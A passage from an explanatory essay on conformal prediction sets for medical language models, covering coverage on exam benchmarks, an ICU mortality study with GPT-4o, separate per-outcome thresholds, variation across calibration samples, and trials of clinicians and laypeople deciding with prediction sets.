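| Diagnostic tests | 86.8%, 1.06 | 90.6%, 1.09 | 94.3%, 1.34 |
| Treatment | 86.8%, 1.09 | 92.2%, 1.17 | 91.1%, 1.34 |
| Other | 82.6%, 1.07 | 91.3%, 1.24 | 87.0%, 1.37 |

Llama missed the 90% target in every specialty and for every question type, while DeepSeek reached it everywhere. OpenBioLLM reached it overall but fell short in gastroenterology, infectious diseases, and obstetrics and gynaecology, and on definitions, diagnosis and "other" questions.

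Overall coverage can hide low coverage in some specialties because higher coverage in others makes up for it. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes the same effect across groups of patients.

Still, these results are little evidence that coverage differs by specialty. With 145 questions and a true coverage of 90%, the measured figure would typically be off by about 2.5 points. For all three models, the differences between specialties in the table are about as large as chance alone would produce. The definitions group seems to have only 15 questions, so OpenBioLLM's 86.7% means 13 out of 15. A larger test could find real gaps. Testoni and Calixto had 320 calibration questions per specialty, so they could have set a separate threshold for each one.

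Llama's overall shortfall in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration data to the test data. Only poor generalisation can explain it, because overconfidence alone doesn't lower coverage. The calibration questions came from the dataset's validation portion, which was presumably easier for Llama than the test portion.

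The table also shows larger sets for DeepSeek than for Llama, although DeepSeek's most frequent answer was right more often (89.7% of the time, against 82.7%). This doesn't show that DeepSeek was less certain, because its sets contained the right answer 8.3 percentage points more often. Llama's sets would grow if its threshold were loose enough for 90% coverage, whereas DeepSeek's could shrink almost to its top answers and still come close to 90%.

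Testoni and Calixto found clearer differences when they measured accuracy and confidence directly across ten open models and eleven specialties. Accuracy was lowest on questions about procedures and operations, where only OpenBioLLM exceeded 70%. Its confidence was also the worst calibrated on these questions, and the least able to separate right answers from wrong ones. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was right only about half the time but had the highest AUROC, meaning its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones.

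The conformal test left out speech and language pathology, the specialty with the most extreme results. All ten models were right only 27% to 35% of the time on it, barely above chance, although most exceeded 75% on clinical psychology. Results this uniform raise doubts about the answer key, though the dataset's creators had reported equally poor results. Whether or not the key is wrong, a threshold set on the six common specialties could give very low coverage on speech and language pathology.

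### When the sets contain every option

Testoni and Calixto adapted their sampling method from Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025), who tested four much smaller models for *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The questions came from MedQA, from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. All had four options, and each model answered each question 20 times. The table gives the average set size at $\alpha=0.1$, then at $\alpha=0.3$:

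| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.57, 2.58 | 4.00, 3.35 | 3.89, 2.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.00, 1.91 | 4.00, 1.94 | 2.43, 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 4.00 | 4.00, 1.06 |

At the usual 90% target, nine of the twelve average set sizes are 4.00, so in those cases the sets contain every answer option. This is probably because the right answer was missing from all 20 samples on more than a tenth of the calibration questions. Those questions get the worst possible score of 1, which raises the threshold to 1, so every option passes, including those the model never chose.

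This also explains why the sets shrink abruptly. Qwen2.5-3B's average set size on MedMCQA falls from 4.00 at an error rate of 0.3 to 1.45 at 0.4. On MedQA, it stays at 4.00 up to an error rate of 0.5, then falls to 0.91 at 0.6.

At $\alpha=0.3$, the larger model in each family had smaller prediction sets wherever both models' sets were smaller than the full list of answer options. At $\alpha=0.1$ on MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-3B looks less certain than the 1B version only because the 3B model's threshold had reached its maximum.

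Ke and colleagues report strict control of the error rate, but their figures contradict this. On MedMCQA, with an allowed error rate of 10%, the prediction sets for Llama-3.2-1B missed the right answer 14% of the time. Those for Llama-3.2-3B missed it 13% to 20% of the time, depending on the share of data used for calibration. The Qwen models' sets never missed, which is expected if every set contains all four options. The results for Llama-3.2-3B can't all be correct, because its sets are reported to always contain every option, and such sets can't miss.

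Counting samples also discarded information contained in the option probabilities. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC was 0.78 with the option probabilities and 0.62 with sampled frequencies. But using the probabilities doesn't guarantee useful sets. Mariya used them, and 67% of the weaker model's sets for Arabic questions still contained every option.

### From the exam to the clinic

These results can be used to compare models on exam questions and to rule out a model whose prediction sets rarely exclude any answers. They are much weaker evidence of how often a set would contain the right answer in a clinic, because the writer of an exam question has already done much of the clinician's work, such as narrowing down the possible answers.

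The exam supplies the answer options, and the 90% guarantee holds only when they include the right one. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the right answer, no prediction set could have contained it, but a model might still have returned a single option with high confidence. In practice, the doctor or the model has to list the possible diagnoses, and the guarantee doesn't cover any they leave out.

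Exam writers also include the symptoms and test results needed for an answer, while in practice a patient may forget to mention a symptom, or the doctor may not yet have ordered the test. Removing the key fact from MedQA questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 82% to 69%. Coverage would probably fall as well if a threshold calibrated on complete questions were applied to the incomplete ones. Machcha and colleagues don't test this, because they calibrated separately for each version of the questions.

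Even the official answer becomes questionable when a fact is missing. The benchmark still counts it as correct, although the annotators usually thought deferring was appropriate, so a model that did as they recommended would lose accuracy. A real patient may also have several reasonable next steps, and an answer key would not list any of them as the only correct one.

High exam scores do not guarantee useful medical answers. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google's Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA questions correctly, a record at the time. Its uncertainty was also informative, since when it deferred on the 45% of questions where its sampled answers agreed least, accuracy on the remaining questions reached 82.5%. But clinicians judged only 61.9% of its full answers to health questions from the public to be in line with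 the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. Further tuning of the same model raised its figure to 92.6%, so the poor answers did not simply reflect a lack of medical knowledge.

Newer models are far more accurate. In Testoni and Calixto's data, GPT-4.1 answered 88% to 90% of questions correctly in the six common specialties. At that accuracy, LAC set sizes at a 90% target provide little information. A 95% or 99% target would provide more and would be closer to what a doctor would want before dismissing a dangerous diagnosis.

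Coverage also counts every miss equally. A set that omits a torn aorta counts the same as one that omits a pulled muscle, so even if a model achieved 90% coverage on real cases, its errors could be concentrated among the diagnoses that are most dangerous to miss.

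## Can prediction sets support decisions about real patients?

Some questions about real patients have a complete list of possible answers, as exam questions do, so the prediction set can't miss an answer because nobody thought of it. One example is whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital or survive. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction to this question in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, using GPT-4o and doctors' and nurses' notes.

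### Predicting death from first-day notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of about 60,000 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues selected 4,714 emergency admissions with acute kidney failure, of which 910 (19.3%) ended in death. They dropped most of the survivors to balance the two outcomes, then removed outliers. This left 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing.

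GPT-4o read each patient's notes from the first 24 hours and answered "Yes" (death) or "No" (survival) 30 times. The nonconformity score of an outcome was one minus its probability, which came from the token probabilities of these answers.

Without conformal prediction, GPT-4o was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. It identified 93% of the patients who died but only 13% of those who survived, because it answered "Yes" for nearly everyone. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. GPT-4o was asked whether the notes suggested that the patient was *at risk* of dying in hospital, and "Yes" is a reasonable answer for someone in intensive care with kidney failure, even if the patient later recovers.

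Long notes also led to errors by the model. Survivors who the model predicted would die had notes averaging 1,812 tokens, compared with 922 for survivors it classified correctly. Many of the long notes described severe infections and emergency treatment at length but contained few signs of improvement.

These are the results for a 90% coverage target. The last two rows follow from the others, because no set was empty:

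| | Deaths | Survivors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.7% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Average set size | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Set contains both outcomes | 54.2% | 79.9% | 67.1% |
| Set contains only the right outcome | 45.5% | 1.2% | 23.3% |
| Set contains only the wrong outcome | 0.3% | 18.9% | 9.6% |

Overall coverage met the target, but two thirds of the sets contained both outcomes. Random sets would need an average of 1.8 outcomes for 90% coverage, so reading the notes reduced the average only slightly. Sets with a single outcome were wrong 29% of the time. Nearly all of these errors were for patients who survived but whose set contained only death.

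### The effect of balancing the data

Marginal coverage depends on the mix of patients. In the balanced group, 90.4% is simply the average of 99.7% and 81.1%. If coverage for each outcome stayed the same in the original group, where 19.3% of patients died, total coverage would be

$$0.193\times 99.7\%+0.807\times 81.1\%\approx 84.7\%,$$

which is below the target. This is an illustration, since Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues did not test the original group. It assumes that the patients they kept were typical of those they dropped, and that may not be true. If the final group was evenly split, it contained 677 deaths, so about a quarter of the original 910 were missing.

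The single-outcome sets would do even worse. Out of 1,000 patients at the original death rate, about 240 would get a set containing only death, and about 150 of those would survive. Another 750 would get a set containing both outcomes, and about ten would get one containing only survival.

A rule that ignores the notes could do better than GPT-4o on both of the usual measures, total coverage and average set size. Suppose the rule always includes survival and adds death for a random 48% of patients. At the original death rate, this gives 90% coverage with an average set size of 1.48, compared with 84.7% and 1.75 for GPT-4o. The rule would be useless in a hospital because it misses about half of the deaths, but neither measure shows this.

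Calibrating on patients at the original death rate would bring total coverage back to 90%, but it would not make coverage equal for the two groups. If the sets still covered nearly all deaths, covering about 88% of survivors would meet the target.

### A separate threshold for each outcome

A more thorough remedy is to calibrate each outcome separately. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022) calls this *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The method uses the calibration patients who died to set the threshold for including death in the prediction set, and those who survived to set the threshold for including survival.

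Suppose the single threshold is 0.85, while the separate thresholds are 0.20 for death and 0.97 for survival. The threshold for death is strict because GPT-4o usually gives patients who die a very high probability of death. Two made-up patients show the difference:

| Probability of death | Score for death | Score for survival | Set, single threshold | Set, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
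| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Death | Both |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Both | Survival |

The second patient's set contains only survival, although GPT-4o assigns death the higher probability, 0.60. The set excludes death because 0.60 would be unusually low for a patient who dies. This corrects for the model's tendency to predict death too often.

Each outcome now has at least 90% coverage on average. As long as the scores of patients with the same outcome keep the same distribution, total coverage is therefore at least 90% at any death rate, and balancing the data would no longer affect this guarantee.

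The first drawback is that each threshold is based on fewer calibration patients, as Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues point out. The second is that coverage of deaths could fall from 99.7% to 90%, so that for one in ten patients who die, the prediction set wouldn't include death. Many hospitals would think better coverage of survivors doesn't justify that.

A hospital could instead allow different error rates, such as 1% for deaths and 10% for survivors. A 1% error rate requires at least 99 calibration deaths, because with fewer the threshold is infinite and every set includes death. At a death rate of 19.3%, collecting 99 deaths takes about 510 patients. For an outcome that affects one patient in 100, collecting 99 cases takes about 9,900.

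Stronger guarantees about rare events require even more data. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that a system makes a certain severe error in fewer than 1% of severe cases. Even if the system makes no such errors in testing, the hospital needs 299 severe cases, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reports this problem in three medical imaging tests. Its method could certify a 5% limit on severe errors in two of them, but a 1% limit in none. After the correction for the number of claims tested, there were too few severe cases to certify the 1% limit, even with no severe errors.

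### One hospital, one calibration sample

Even with the right mix of patients, a hospital may draw an unlucky calibration sample. Kladny and colleagues argue that the usual guarantee, which averages over many calibration samples, doesn't match how hospitals would use the method. A hospital would more likely calibrate once and apply the same threshold to every new patient. If the calibration patients happened to be easy cases, the threshold would be too low for everyone who came later.

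We can work out how much coverage varies between calibration samples. If the scores are independent and have no ties, coverage for a given sample follows a beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\ n+1-k),\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

To see why, replace each calibration score by the share of all patients whose right answer would score at or below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, and its share is exactly the coverage it will give on new patients. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ evenly spread random numbers has this beta distribution. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, which is the ordinary guarantee, and its standard deviation is

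$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}.$$

For a 90% target, this gives the following:

| Calibration patients | Distribution | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of samples | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 8.3 points | 69.2% to 99.7% | 20% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 83.6% to 95.1% | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | Beta(4501, 500) | 0.4 points | 89.2% to 90.8% | Practically zero |

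Kladny and colleagues' results agree with the first row. They classified microscope images of colon tissue into nine types and recalibrated many times. Coverage fell below 85% in 19% of the calibrations that used ten images and in almost none of those that used 200.

If 20 hospitals each calibrated on 100 patients, about one of them would have coverage below 85%, and it would have to test its sets on more labelled cases to find out. Separate thresholds make low coverage more likely. At a death rate of 19.3%, a sample of 100 patients contains about 19 deaths, so the chance that coverage of deaths falls below 85% is about 20%.

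A hospital can guard against an unlucky calibration sample by using a stricter threshold. With 100 calibration patients, using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 95% confidence that coverage is 90% or higher. This raises average coverage to 95%, which makes the sets larger. With 5,000 patients, the same confidence requires average coverage of only about 90.7%. Quach and colleagues used the same kind of two-level guarantee for sampled answers. The guarantee does not account for later changes in the patients or the model.

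### What a doctor can do with a set

Doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses, so a prediction set is a familiar kind of answer. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) draws on interviews with clinicians to identify two uses for these sets, ruling a diagnosis in and ruling it out. A set with several diagnoses can also prompt a doctor to refer the case to a specialist or order another test.

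*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) describes a breast cancer patient whose prediction set contained three labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The set showed that the patient needed further laboratory tests before treatment, whereas a single label would not have shown this uncertainty. Similarly, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), a lung cancer study, treats an ambiguous set as a reason for closer monitoring or more tests, not for changing treatment.

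In the tests that included the breast cancer example, the prediction set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases that the model had misclassified. That sounds like strong evidence for sets, but high coverage produces such figures almost automatically. If every set includes the top answer, accuracy is $a$ and coverage is $c$, then the share of errors "rescued" in this way is

$$\frac{c-a}{1-a}.$$

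GPT-4o's predictions of death were 53% accurate, and its prediction sets had 90.4% coverage. The sets therefore "rescued" about 80% of its errors, meaning that they included the true outcome when the prediction was wrong, but they did so mostly by listing both outcomes.

A set containing both survival and death gives a doctor no new information about a patient in intensive care. It could still be a reason to refer the case for review, but only if such sets were rare enough to single out certain patients. In the mortality study, this rule would send two thirds of the balanced group for review, or three quarters at the original death rate. The sets would be no better for the other two uses, since they could rule out death for only about 1% of patients, and a set containing only death would be right about 37% of the time.

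*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often also included classes that the experts considered unlikely.

A set also leaves out information that matters for treatment. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects if the patient's risk of death is above 30%. Two patients with risks of 20% and 70% may both have the set {death, survival}, but only the second should get the treatment. Well-calibrated probabilities would distinguish them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use sets in a decision is underdefined. Probabilities are the better choice here only if they are reliable, and GPT-4o's were badly overconfident in this study.

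### Do people decide better with prediction sets?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest evidence in favour of sets, from a randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. One group worked alone, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and the third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as those lists.

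People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. Another group, whose conformal sets were slightly larger on average (2.77 answers instead of 2.49), was right 56.9% of the time. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer.

However, on two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people using the sets. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time. If only accuracy mattered, users would have done better on those two tasks by always accepting the model's answer.

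The display also stated the probability that the set contained the correct answer, such as 92%. Participants chose an answer from the conformal set at about the stated rate. That was reasonable here, but the same display could be dangerous with GPT-4o's predictions of death. A doctor might see "90%" above a set containing only death, even though about 63% of such patients would survive at the original death rate.

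*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Only the top-one and top-ten displays included the model's probabilities. On easy photographs, people shown conformal sets did no better than people shown the other displays, and sometimes did worse.

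Sets were more useful when Zhang and colleagues made photographs hard to recognise by adding effects such as blur or frost. They divided these difficult images by set size:

| Help | Accuracy, smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Accuracy, larger sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

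In the first group of images, sets nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help. In the second, they made no clear difference, while the other two displays lowered accuracy. People can also overlook the right answer in a set. When people with sets answered wrongly on undamaged photographs, the set contained the right answer 60% of the time.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) also found, in an earlier experiment with 120 people reported in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, that sets worked better than a single answer but that very large sets were unhelpful. This experiment is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that its accuracy comparison had only 15 people per group, and Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked the images by hand, which invalidates the coverage guarantee.

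### Two experiments with clinicians

Doctors may not respond to prediction sets the way people labelling everyday photographs do. Two randomised experiments with clinicians tested related kinds of help, but not conformal sets.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some saw five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, each with a short justification. They were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

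The two outputs differed in accuracy as well as format. The diagnosis given with step-by-step reasoning was right in 80% of cases. The list also contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, but its first entry was right in only 65%, so the radiologists with the list had to find the right entry themselves. The list always had five entries, so its length didn't indicate how certain the model was, whereas the size of a conformal set might.

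The other experiment tested what happens when a model leaves a decision to the doctor. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written cases. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. One group saw all of the model's predictions, including wrong ones. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions where the system withheld, or would have withheld, a prediction:

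| Help | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Showing wrong predictions harmed decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that clinicians perform substantially worse when AI advice is wrong. This is a serious concern for the mortality study, where the prediction sets for almost one in five survivors contained only death.

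Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work and by only 2 among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare these groups.

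Like a deferral message, a set containing both outcomes leaves the decision to the doctor, so a hospital can't assume that doctors who see such a set will decide as they would have without the model. The set's effect may differ from that of a deferral message, which doesn't list death or any other outcome. To measure the set's effect, a hospital would have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the sets, and count missed and unneeded treatments separately.
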